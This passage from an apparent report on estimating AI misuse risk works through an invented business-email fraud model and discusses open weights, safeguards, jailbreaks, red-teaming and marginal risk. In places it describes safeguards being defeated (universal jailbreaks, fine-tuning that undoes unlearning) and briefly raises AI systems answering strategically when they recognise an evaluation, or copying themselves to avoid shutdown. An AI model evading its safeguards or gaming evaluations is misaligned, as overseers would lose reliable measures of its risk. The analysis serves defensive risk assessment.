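| Enter the correspondence credibly | 0.10 | 0.10 or 0.40 (mean 0.15) |
| Get a payment approved | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Move the money before recall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $30 million |

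About five-sixths of the simulation's runs give a loss of $20 million, and the rest give a loss of $80 million. The average loss is $30 million, three times the baseline, although no run produces that figure. For someone who could tolerate losses of up to $50 million, the one-in-six chance of exceeding that limit is more useful than the average.

In Murray and colleagues' method, the runs differ only because of uncertainty about the parameters, and leave out chance variation from year to year. That variation makes little difference to the total when there are hundreds of frauds a year, but it matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, since most years would pass without one.

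### When parameters move together

The $30 million estimate assumes that the number of attempts has nothing to do with whether the AI model makes the fraud more convincing. That is doubtful, since groups would probably try more often if the method worked better. Suppose, still in the invented example, that each group makes 80 attempts a year in the low case and 200 in the high case. Attempts still average 100, and the chance of entering the correspondence still averages 0.15. The expected loss changes all the same:

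low case: 200 × 80 × 0.01 × $100,000 = $16 million

high case: 200 × 200 × 0.04 × $100,000 = $160 million

expected loss: (5/6 × $16 million) + (1/6 × $160 million) = $40 million

Expected harm is a third higher because the high values now occur together, even though neither average has changed. The worst case has also doubled, from $80 million to $160 million.

Drawing all the values in a run from one expert preserves some of this dependence. Suppose five of six experts expect 80 attempts and a 0.10 chance of success, and the sixth expects 200 attempts and a 0.40 chance. Keeping each expert's answers together gives an estimated harm of $40 million, while mixing answers from different experts gives $30 million. The method doesn't capture links within one expert's own uncertainty, such as when an expert who is wrong about the first number is probably wrong about the second. Tying several parameters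 to the same benchmark result helps a little, since a more capable model then raises them all.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. But modelling the link between every pair of parameters takes a lot of work, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45. Each link needs its own estimate, and a poor estimate can add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong reason to use few parameters. An analyst can also choose the one or two links most likely to matter and work through a low and a high case, as above.

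Dependence doesn't always raise the total. If companies responded to a wave of fraud by checking payments more carefully, the chance of approval would fall as attempts rose, and an estimate that assumed the two were independent would be too high. Murray and colleagues hold defences fixed in their cyber models because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

### What the cyber models found

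Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. The first was the best available in late 2025, when the leading model solved 55% of Cybench and the leading agent 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could do everything the two benchmarks test. For both levels, they assumed that attackers had unrestricted access. Human experts made estimates for ransomware against small companies, and language models playing the part of experts made estimates for all nine scenarios.

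At the late-2025 level, estimated harm exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. At the higher level, the estimates rose considerably further and their ranges widened. The higher level is probably the better guide to a model released today, although it too reflects only the skills that two benchmarks measure.

Murray and colleagues divided the total change among the model's parameters to find which ones AI changed most. When a model multiplies its parameters, each parameter's share depends on the logarithm of the ratio of its new mean to its old mean. In the invented fraud example, attempts double and the chance of entering the correspondence rises by half, so the total triples. Attempts account for log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%, of the change, and the chance of entering the correspondence accounts for the other 37%.

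The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage per attack each mattered a great deal in some of the nine cyber scenarios and little in others. Attempts per attacker never contributed most. The language models' written reasons included limits that AI doesn't remove, such as the risk of being caught and a lack of infrastructure. Within the chance of success, the summary of results highlights gaining entry, running malicious code and carrying out the final damaging act. The detailed results add spreading through the victim's network and gaining greater access rights. The pattern varied between scenarios, so neither list is a reliable guide to where AI helps most.

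The largest increase at the late-2025 level was in phishing by amateurs. In the language models' rationales, this increase came from AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had doubted that writing emails was what limited phishing. The cyber study can't settle the disagreement because its result is an estimate by language models, not an observation of more successful phishing.

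Estimated harm fell below the baseline in two scenarios, espionage by top-level state attackers and ransomware against large companies. The explanation generated by the language models was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long upper end, while the language models tended to return narrower and more even ranges. Suppose an estimator starts with the earlier fraud figures, a range of $20,000 to $340,000 and a best guess of $60,000, and replaces them with a range of $40,000 to $100,000 and a best guess of $70,000. The best guess rises, but the mean falls from $100,000 to $70,000. At least part of the apparent benefit to defenders therefore comes from how the estimators expressed uncertainty.

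Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and describe them as a starting point for criticism. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, to add up the harm from one attack sequence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, instead use these networks to estimate whether a threat as a whole crosses a limit that should trigger action, and they include defences in the diagram. Their case study is phishing.

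That makes it easier to represent the balance between attack and defence, but a standard network can't contain loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond. Its probability tables also grow quickly. An outcome with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, unless the analyst simplifies the model.

### Checking the reviewers and the language models

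Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch bad baseline estimates. They gave one cybersecurity reviewer a scenario with 12 probabilities, after altering three of them and rewriting the supporting reasons to match. The reviewer objected to all three. They had raised one best guess from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested about 60%. They had raised another from 70% to 90%, which the reviewer thought a little high. They had lowered the third from 90% to 25%, and the reviewer replied that the step would not be a significant obstacle for attackers.

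This evidence is encouraging but weak. The only reviewer knew in advance that some values might be false, and two of the changes were very large. The published record covers only the three altered steps, so it doesn't show how many of the nine genuine estimates the reviewer would have disputed. A stronger test would use several reviewers, smaller errors and no warning.

Language models could make up for the shortage of experts if their estimates are good enough. Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five expert profiles and asked it to estimate the same parameters as the human panel. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% too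 low, the total would be about 37 times too low. In the ransomware model, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could exceed the language model's by more than a factor of ten.

The language model's estimates also agreed more closely with one another than the humans' did, perhaps because the five profiles were too alike. Some of its estimates fell as the benchmark task got harder, which makes little sense because a model that can do the harder task can do the easier ones too. Eight of the nine cyber scenarios depend entirely on language-model estimates, so their totals may be systematically low.

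Simulated experts can agree with people and still be inaccurate, because the people may be wrong. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, therefore added tests with known answers. They hid one AI agent's result on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' results and descriptions. With the two most advanced models in the study, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the remaining agents. When they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of the accuracy disappeared, so the panels were using the evidence and not just the pattern of numbers.

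The stated ranges were much less reliable, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A Monte Carlo simulation uses those ranges as well as the central estimates, so an analyst who took the ranges at face value would understate the uncertainty in the total. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting how often criminals will succeed, because the panel sees many similar results before it predicts a score.

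Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, two on cyber risk and one on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the humans on most quantities, and differed most on open-ended counts and distant forecasts. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz traced one consistent gap to an ambiguity in the question. After they clarified the wording and reran the panel, the estimates became consistent. Language models may currently be most useful in elicitation for testing questions cheaply before they go to human experts, who have time to answer them only once or twice.

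Jackson and colleagues also object that using language models to judge the risks of language models is circular, because the estimators share the designs, and often the training data, of the systems they assess. As models get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, their answers could also become biased or strategic. Jackson and colleagues would still use language models as estimators, but alongside human experts and with checks against outside data.

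### The case for and against numbers

The most obvious objection to quantification is false precision. The invented fraud model multiplies seven quantities, so if each could be wrong by a factor of two, the product could be wrong by a factor of 128. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a typical error would be a factor of about six. Errors with a common cause would not cancel in this way, since an analyst who overestimated AI in general would overestimate several parameters at once. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detail was worthwhile when there was so little data, because a more complex model can look more accurate while depending on more guesses.

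Reporting ranges answers part of this objection, provided that the analyst presents them as prominently as the average. Another answer is to use broad bands, as Wisakanto and colleagues do. Their bands span orders of magnitude and combine into a ten-level scale of risk. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million, the invented estimates of $30 million and $40 million would both fall within it, and nobody would argue over the difference. The drawback is that small changes matter too much near a boundary. The $10 million baseline lies exactly on one, so a slight change in one parameter would determine whether AI seemed to raise the risk by a whole band or not at all.

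A deeper criticism is that splitting a risk into steps may not be the best way to estimate its size. An expert who considers the whole question can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as better defences after the first big losses. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports estimates by 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, an account of the same study, gives the year in question as 2028. The median specialist estimated a baseline chance of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* takes the same direct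 approach to financial losses from cybercrime.

Direct estimates are quick, but they don't show which step accounts for the increase, so they are little help in choosing a safeguard or a test. Two experts who both answer 1.5% may also be thinking of different events. The step-by-step method makes the scenario explicit, but it makes every expert use the analyst's structure. The two methods are most useful together, because if experts agree on every step but reject the total, they probably think the model omits something important, and the analyst should find out what it is.

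The critics have a strong case about extreme outcomes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their three-point estimates describe uncertainty about an average, and that people find it hard to account for rare disasters when estimating an average. Suppose, in the invented example, that one successful fraud in a thousand cost $50 million instead of the usual $100,000. The true average loss would be about $150,000. With 100 successful frauds a year, five years of complete records would have about a 60% chance of containing no such case, in which case the analyst would have no reason to suspect an error. This is another reason to model very large losses separately.

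Defenders of quantification argue that numerical estimates can at least be proved wrong. This is an advantage for common kinds of cybercrime. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before trials that compare people with and without AI help, and to check other predictions against security companies' records of attacks. One of their ransomware models predicts a rise in a particular kind of extortion that should be large enough for those companies to notice. Even if they see a rise, it will be hard to say what caused it, because AI capabilities and attackers' behaviour change at the same time.

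The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of the AI disasters that the most important risk models describe and are meant to prevent. Analysts can still test parts of such a model, such as the estimated uplift for a single step, but they can't test the overall estimate and shouldn't present it as though they could.

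How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the estimate is used for. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current methods probably produce lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable. The exact total may not matter when choosing between protective measures, because two risk models that give different damage estimates can still rank the measures in the same order.

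But rankings can also depend on the assumptions. In the invented example, one measure halves the chance that a company approves a false payment, and another limits each group to 50 attempts a year. If the number of attempts doesn't depend on how well the AI model works, both measures cut the expected loss from $30 million to $15 million. If groups make 80 attempts in the low case and 200 in the high case, the first measure cuts the loss from $40 million to $20 million, and the second cuts it to $15 million because it prevents the most attempts in the case where the fraud works best.

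## Accounting for the conditions of release

The $30 million estimate in the invented fraud example assumes that all 200 groups can use the AI model and that nothing slows them down. Murray and colleagues made a similar assumption when they asked experts to imagine attackers with full access. This assumption suits a model that anyone can download, but it overstates the risk from a model that only a few vetted companies can use. Before using an estimate to decide about a release, an analyst has to work out which parameters that release would change.

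### A checklist of release conditions

The EU's *Code of Practice* lists 13 sources of risk besides a model's capabilities and propensities, and the list works well as a checklist. These sources cover how a developer sets up and distributes the model and the setting in which people use it. The Code doesn't connect them to quantities in a risk model, but it is easy to see where most of them fit in the invented fraud example.

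| Conditions on the Code's list | What they change in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Release and distribution strategy; number of business users and end-users | How many of the 200 groups can use the model |
| Theft or leaks of the model; weak infrastructure security | The same number, but suddenly and against the developer's wishes |
| Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | Attempts per group, and success at steps where a tool does the work, such as profiling a company |
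| Scalability; level of human oversight | Attempts per group, since a model that needs little supervision lets one person run many frauds at once |
| Ease of removing guardrails | Attempts and step probabilities, which move towards their values for an unprotected model |
| Balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the setting | Number of groups, chance of approval, chance of recall and loss per fraud |
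| Interactions with other AI models and systems | Any step where a second model makes up for a weakness in the first |
| Poor explainability or transparency | No single quantity, but wider ranges for several |
| Inappropriate use, such as relying on the model for work it does badly | Nothing here, because it belongs in an accident scenario |

The Code describes its list as non-exhaustive, and an analyst should add an entry for equally capable models from other developers. The number of users affects the amount of harm more directly in accident scenarios than in fraud scenarios. If an assistant gives dangerous health advice in a fixed share of conversations, twice as many conversations will produce about twice as much harm.

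### Who gets access

Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps the AI model on its own computers and gives customers remote access. It checks customers' identities, and only 50 of the 200 fraud groups get past the checks. A group that uses the model causes an expected loss of $150,000 a year, compared with $50,000 for a group without it.

expected loss per year = (50 × $150,000) + (150 × $50,000) = $15 million

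The total falls by half, from $30 million to $15 million. The harm that the AI model adds to the $10 million baseline falls by three quarters, from $20 million to $5 million, although the model's test scores haven't changed.

This assumes that the 50 groups are typical, which is doubtful because identity checks tend to stop the least resourceful criminals. If those 50 groups had already caused half of the baseline losses, the total would be $20 million. The analyst therefore needs to estimate which attackers would get access as well as how many.

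Now suppose another developer publishes an equally capable model after six months, and all 200 groups can download and use it immediately. Losses run at $15 million a year for the first half of the year and $30 million a year for the second.

expected loss for the year = (½ × $15 million) + (½ × $30 million) = $22.5 million

Compared with an unrestricted release on the first day, the identity checks have prevented $7.5 million of losses, all in the first six months. A restriction of this kind mainly gives companies and banks time. It is worth more if they use that time to improve their own checks, which would also lower losses after the open model appears.

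### Downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set by the developer during training, that determine how the model responds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy or make sure that every copy receives a safety update. A risk model for a hosted service can include the developer's responses to misuse, such as banning accounts or closing the service, but the analyst has to leave most of these responses out of a risk model for downloadable weights.

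*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of release for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to those of an AI developer. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The number of people who can use an unprotected version therefore depends on whether someone able to make one chooses to share it.

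For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights after further training. Tests of the model as released can show only part of this. Tse and colleagues also conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. A risk model can help to estimate the difference. In the invented example, the restricted model adds $100,000 of losses for each of 50 groups, or $5 million in total. An open model would add the same total if it helped all 200 groups a quarter as much, adding $25,000 of losses for each.

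The need for computing power partly limits this spread. The largest models take expensive hardware and technical skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a small fraud group could rent access from someone who has the hardware. The analyst should estimate what that access would cost per attempt rather than assume that everyone or no one can afford it.

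The safeguards inside the weights have a poor record. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough to undo leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Filtering that knowledge out of the original training data is much more durable, though an attacker can still supply the missing information through a search tool or a document. Filtering would do little against the invented fraud, which depends on ordinary skills such as writing business emails.

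A developer can also release a model in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Each stage needs its own risk estimate, and publishing the weights needs the most caution because the developer can't reverse it.

### Safeguards as parameters

A safeguard that blocks 90% of harmful requests usually does not reduce the risk by 90%, because a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again. Instead of multiplying the risk by the share of requests that get through, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) measures how much extra time an attacker needs because of the safeguard.

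In their example, a hypothetical developer runs a hosted assistant that refuses harmful requests, scans conversations and bans suspicious accounts. The developer hires a red team to get past these safeguards and obtain answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long each member takes to get each answer. Bans would interrupt this work, so red-team members keep their accounts, and the developer adds a penalty to their recorded time whenever it would have banned them. A second team tries to get round the identity checks to show how large that penalty should be.

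The calculation also needs two curves, which experts estimate. The first, p(t), is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The second, f(t), shows how much time attackers are willing to spend.

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from each success. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. Safeguards change the first curve:

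p(with safeguards) at time r/Q + E(r) = p(without safeguards) at time r/Q

In this formula, r is the number of requests an attacker has made, Q is how many they make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time they lose to evading safeguards to make them. An attacker who could have reached a given chance of success in 60 days without safeguards might need 100 with them, and one unwilling to spend more than 60 days would give up with a lower chance. The developer then subtracts the baseline risk to find the harm the release adds.

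The same idea applies to the invented fraud example, with all 200 groups having access again. Suppose each group has 1,000 working hours a year and the AI model cuts the time for an attempt from 20 hours to 10, which gives the 50 attempts in the baseline and the 100 with AI. Safeguards that added five hours to every attempt would cut each group's attempts to about 67, and total losses from $30 million to $20 million. If each group could instead spend 100 hours finding one trick that always works, it would have time for 90 attempts, and losses would be $27 million. If somebody posted the trick online, losses would return to $30 million. The analyst therefore needs to know whether evading the safeguards takes extra time on every attempt, once per group, or once for all groups. If the model's weights can be downloaded, a modified copy can reduce that time to almost nothing for everyone who finds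 it.

Safeguards can also fail suddenly. Clymer and colleagues simulated the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the assistant answer as if it had no safeguards. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would be quick enough. The risk rose slowly because attackers in their scenario needed a long time to cause harm. Fraud does harm much faster. In the invented example, each month without the five-hour safeguards would add about $800,000 in losses. Clymer and colleagues leave open the problem of threats that develop faster than a developer can respond.

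Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, assumes a fixed number of attempts a year and treats time as the only thing the assistant changes. The result also depends on the red team being at least as skilled and motivated as real attackers. Developers can choose pessimistic values throughout, but they warn that this could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Even a rough calculation is more informative than a blocking rate, because it shows how attackers' persistence and the developer's response time affect the result.

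### Trusted-access programmes

Some developers give selected users a version of a model with fewer restrictions. A biosecurity researcher, for example, may need answers that the public version refuses to give. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a security organisation, proposes checking the identity and legitimacy of users of specialised biological tools.

A programme that gives vetted users a model with weaker safeguards reduces the number of potential attackers, but raises the chance that any one of them would succeed. This is because the model refuses less and the users may be skilled enough to act on its output. If the programme had one-thousandth as many users as the public service, the expected harm from misuse would be the same if each user were a thousand times more likely to cause it. Vetting should make malicious users rarer, but an insider could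 turn hostile or a criminal could steal an account.

Tests of the public version can't settle which effect is larger. To do that, an analyst would need results for the version that trusted users get, an estimate of how often vetting fails and evidence about what skilled people can do with the model. Yet *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations of biological risk had largely focused on standard external deployment, and that trusted-access programmes had received less consistent attention. GovAI listed evaluating these programmes first among its five priority areas.

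### Marginal risk and its critics

Marginal risk is the difference a model makes to risk compared with a stated alternative. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to the misuse of open models, comparing them with closed models or existing technology such as web search. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

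The marginal risk depends heavily on the alternative. In the second half of the invented year, all 200 groups already have the open model. If the first developer drops its identity checks, expected losses stay at $30 million a year, so the marginal risk is zero. Keeping the checks would inconvenience honest customers without preventing any fraud.

But suppose both developers had released their models to everyone on the same day. Removing either model would leave losses at $30 million a year, because the groups would use the other. Each developer could correctly report that its marginal risk was zero. Removing both would cut losses to $10 million, so together the models add $20 million that appears in neither developer's figure. The main objection to marginal risk is that every developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others.

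*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem over time. If developers compare each new model with the riskiest one already available, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* adds that a developer can make any increase look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month would together add about 10%. One reader replied with an example of three developers, each 80% likely to build a superintelligent AI and only 10% likely to have made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with all three and 86% with two, so the third developer adds only three percentage points to a risk that is already very high.

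*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to weaken its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the case for considering competitors, which is that a fixed standard could handicap a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

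Williams and colleagues explain that a marginal risk of zero is rarer than it seems, because attackers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using the two together. In the invented example, if only 50 of the 150 groups without access to the first model switch to the open one because the rest can't run it, losses are $20 million a year, and dropping the identity checks would raise them to $30 million. The argument for zero marginal risk is even weaker for accidents, which increase with the number of people using a poorly protected model.

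A developer should report both the marginal risk and the total risk. The marginal risk, reported with the alternative used for comparison and its date, shows whether withholding or restricting this model would help. The total risk, measured against a fixed baseline without AI, shows whether the combined risk from all models is acceptable. One developer may be unable to reduce the total alone, but a regulator or an agreement between developers could. If developers reported only marginal risk, every figure could be zero even when the total was high enough to require such action.

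### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. According to Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, the aim was to reduce misuse and give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

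The length of a restriction on release is a poor measure of its benefit unless the analyst also estimates how fast defenders can find and repair flaws. The number of attacks a restriction prevented is unknown, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the same months under an open release.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. A risk model that counts only a hosted service's approved customers would miss attackers who use either route.

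The NCSC also found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. This suggests that the rise came largely from more attempts and more attackers, and little from new techniques. In Murray and colleagues' cyber models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of added risk. The NCSC's account is a reason to re-examine that parameter, though it doesn't separate extra attempts by existing attackers from attempts by new ones.

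The next wave of attacks may differ from those in the autumn. On 1 December, the NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the risk had changed. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. An analyst modelling the release of either model should not assume that it would only speed up familiar attacks.

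Similarly, a risk model shouldn't treat the number of software flaws discovered as a number of attacks. By early November, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Attackers may still need time to catch up. If they kept exploiting the same share of flaws, doubling the discoveries would double the number of exploited flaws, but that number still wouldn't show how many victims each flaw affected.

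Defenders make some of the discoveries. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credited AI with helping people to find and fix flaws faster than ever, and a fix lowers an attacker's chance of success once organisations install it. However, the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The effects of giving both sides the same model may not cancel out, so an analyst should estimate separately how quickly each side would put it to use.

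## Choosing which evaluations to run

A developer with a finished risk model still has more possible tests than it has time to run. In the invented fraud example, it could test how well the AI model researches companies, imitates suppliers, answers a suspicious clerk or plans bank transfers. Each test would make some estimate more precise, but extra precision helps only if it could change the developer's decision. Murray and colleagues therefore argue for running the experiments with the highest value of information.

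An analyst can use the risk model to rank the candidates:

1. Name the decision and work out how much harm would change it.
2. Vary each parameter across its plausible range, to see which ones could move the estimate past that point.
3. Find the parameters on which experts disagree most, and find out why.
4. For each parameter that still matters, ask whether any plausible result of a feasible test would change the decision.
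5. Compare what the test is worth with its cost and the delay it causes.

The analyst waits until near the end to consider which tests are available. This guards against starting from whatever is already measurable, a habit Touzet and colleagues criticised.

### The decision point

Suppose, in the invented example, that the developer can add a safeguard to the AI model. It costs $20 million a year, including the inconvenience to honest customers, and it halves the harm from this kind of fraud. If H is the expected harm per year without the safeguard, adding it pays when

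H ÷ 2 + $20 million < H

Adding the safeguard lowers the total cost when H, the harm without it, is above $40 million. The current estimate of H is $30 million, so the developer would leave the safeguard out. Adding it would bring the total cost to $35 million, with $15 million of harm and $20 million for the safeguard.

A decision point can also come from a fixed limit on risk. In the British nuclear industry, for example, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that setting such limits in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. It also warns that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the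 paper recommends using limits to inform decisions but not to determine them, mainly by helping developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that trigger extra safeguards.

In the invented fraud model, if every other factor is at its average, the expected harm is $200 million multiplied by the chance that a group enters the correspondence credibly. It reaches $40 million when that chance is 0.20. A test of this step therefore needs to show whether the chance would be above or below 0.20 for fraudsters using the AI model. This developer doesn't need the test to distinguish 0.10 from 0.12, because both are below 0.20.

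All of this assumes the decision is still open. If the managers will release the AI model without the safeguard whatever the tests show, no test has any value for this decision, though it might still help banks or regulators with their own decisions.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result of a calculation depends on each of its inputs. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one input from its lowest plausible value to its highest while keeping the others at their averages, and records how the result changes.

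So far, the invented example has treated only one step as uncertain. Suppose the experts now give ranges for two more quantities, with the same averages as before. Each group might make between 60 and 200 attempts a year, with an average of 100, and the chance that a company approves the payment might be between 0.2 and 0.3, with an average of 0.25. The model multiplies its quantities, so changing any one of them changes the $30 million estimate in proportion.

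| Quantity in the invented example | Harm at the low value | Harm at the high value | Value at which harm reaches $40m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the correspondence credibly (0.10 to 0.40, average 0.15) | $30m × 0.10 ÷ 0.15 = $20m | $30m × 0.40 ÷ 0.15 = $80m | 0.20 |
| Attempts per group per year (60 to 200, average 100) | $30m × 60 ÷ 100 = $18m | $30m × 200 ÷ 100 = $60m | 133 |
| Get a payment approved (0.2 to 0.3, average 0.25) | $30m × 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = $24m | $30m × 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = $36m | 0.33 |

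The chance of entering the correspondence is the best candidate for an evaluation, because its plausible values put the harm on either side of $40 million and the developer can test it before release. Every plausible value for the chance of payment approval leaves the harm below $40 million, so testing that step can't change the decision by itself. The number of attempts could change the decision, but the developer can't measure it before release. A trial could time how long an attempt takes with the AI model's help, but it couldn't show whether criminals would spend the time saved on more fraud.

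This ranking differs from a ranking of where AI adds most to the risk. A parameter can contribute a lot to the risk and still need no test if its value is already known fairly well. In the invented example, the rise in attempts accounts for most of the increase over the baseline, but testing a different quantity is more useful.

The results depend on how accurate the experts' ranges are. If the experts are overconfident about payment approval, their narrow range keeps that step off the list of tests, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct them. As a partial remedy, the analyst can use the last column of the table to ask the experts whether AI-written replies could persuade one company in three to pay. If they hesitate to rule this out, their range was too narrow.

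Changing one quantity at a time also misses the effects of combinations. For their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues used Borgonovo's delta, which allows for these effects. It compares the whole spread of possible totals with the spread that remains once one factor is known. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty, and none of them explained the spread alone. This suggests that a single test is unlikely to be decisive, and that an evaluator could either run several tests or use one to inform a more specific decision. A parameter that explains little of the total uncertainty may still determine whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile.

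### Where experts disagree

Murray and colleagues also suggest looking for the disagreements between experts that most affect the total. A simulation can produce the same spread whether the experts share the same uncertainty or disagree with each other. In the invented example, all six experts might think there is a one-in-six chance that the AI model raises the probability of entering the correspondence to 0.40. Or five might be sure that the model makes no difference, while the sixth is sure that it raises the probability to 0.40.

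If the experts on a panel disagree, they may have understood the question differently. Before paying for a test, the analyst can reword the question more clearly, which costs almost nothing and might resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, the analyst can ask each expert what test result would change their estimate, and by how much. Suppose the sixth expert expects criminals to combine the AI model with stolen emails, but the proposed test includes none. A reassuring result would not change this expert's estimate, so the developer should change the test or drop it.

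The widest disagreements may be about quantities such as the number of attackers, as in the cyber study. Evaluating the AI model usually can't settle those, so a large disagreement may be a reason to spend money on police records or interviews with fraud investigators instead.

Even a well-chosen evaluation may settle less than its designers hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study of 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds. By the end, the median estimate of that risk was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities,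 such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

Part of the reason is that the two groups needed different evidence. The concerned group's most informative questions were mostly about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Some much-discussed topics, including progress in many AI capabilities, were not very informative for either group. A test result bears much less directly on a question about 2100 than on a single step in a fraud, so a risk modeller can hope to do better than 5%. But a developer that wants its results to persuade critics should ask them, before choosing a test, which result would change their minds.

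### What a test is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal could reduce expected loss if someone made the best possible use of it. This value is easiest to calculate for a perfect test, which always gives the right answer at once.

In the invented example, the developer would leave the safeguard out if it had to choose now, at an expected cost of $30 million. Suppose it could first learn the true chance of entering the correspondence:

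low case (probability 5/6): leave the safeguard out, at a cost of $20 million

high case (probability 1/6): add the safeguard, at a cost of $80 million ÷ 2 + $20 million = $60 million

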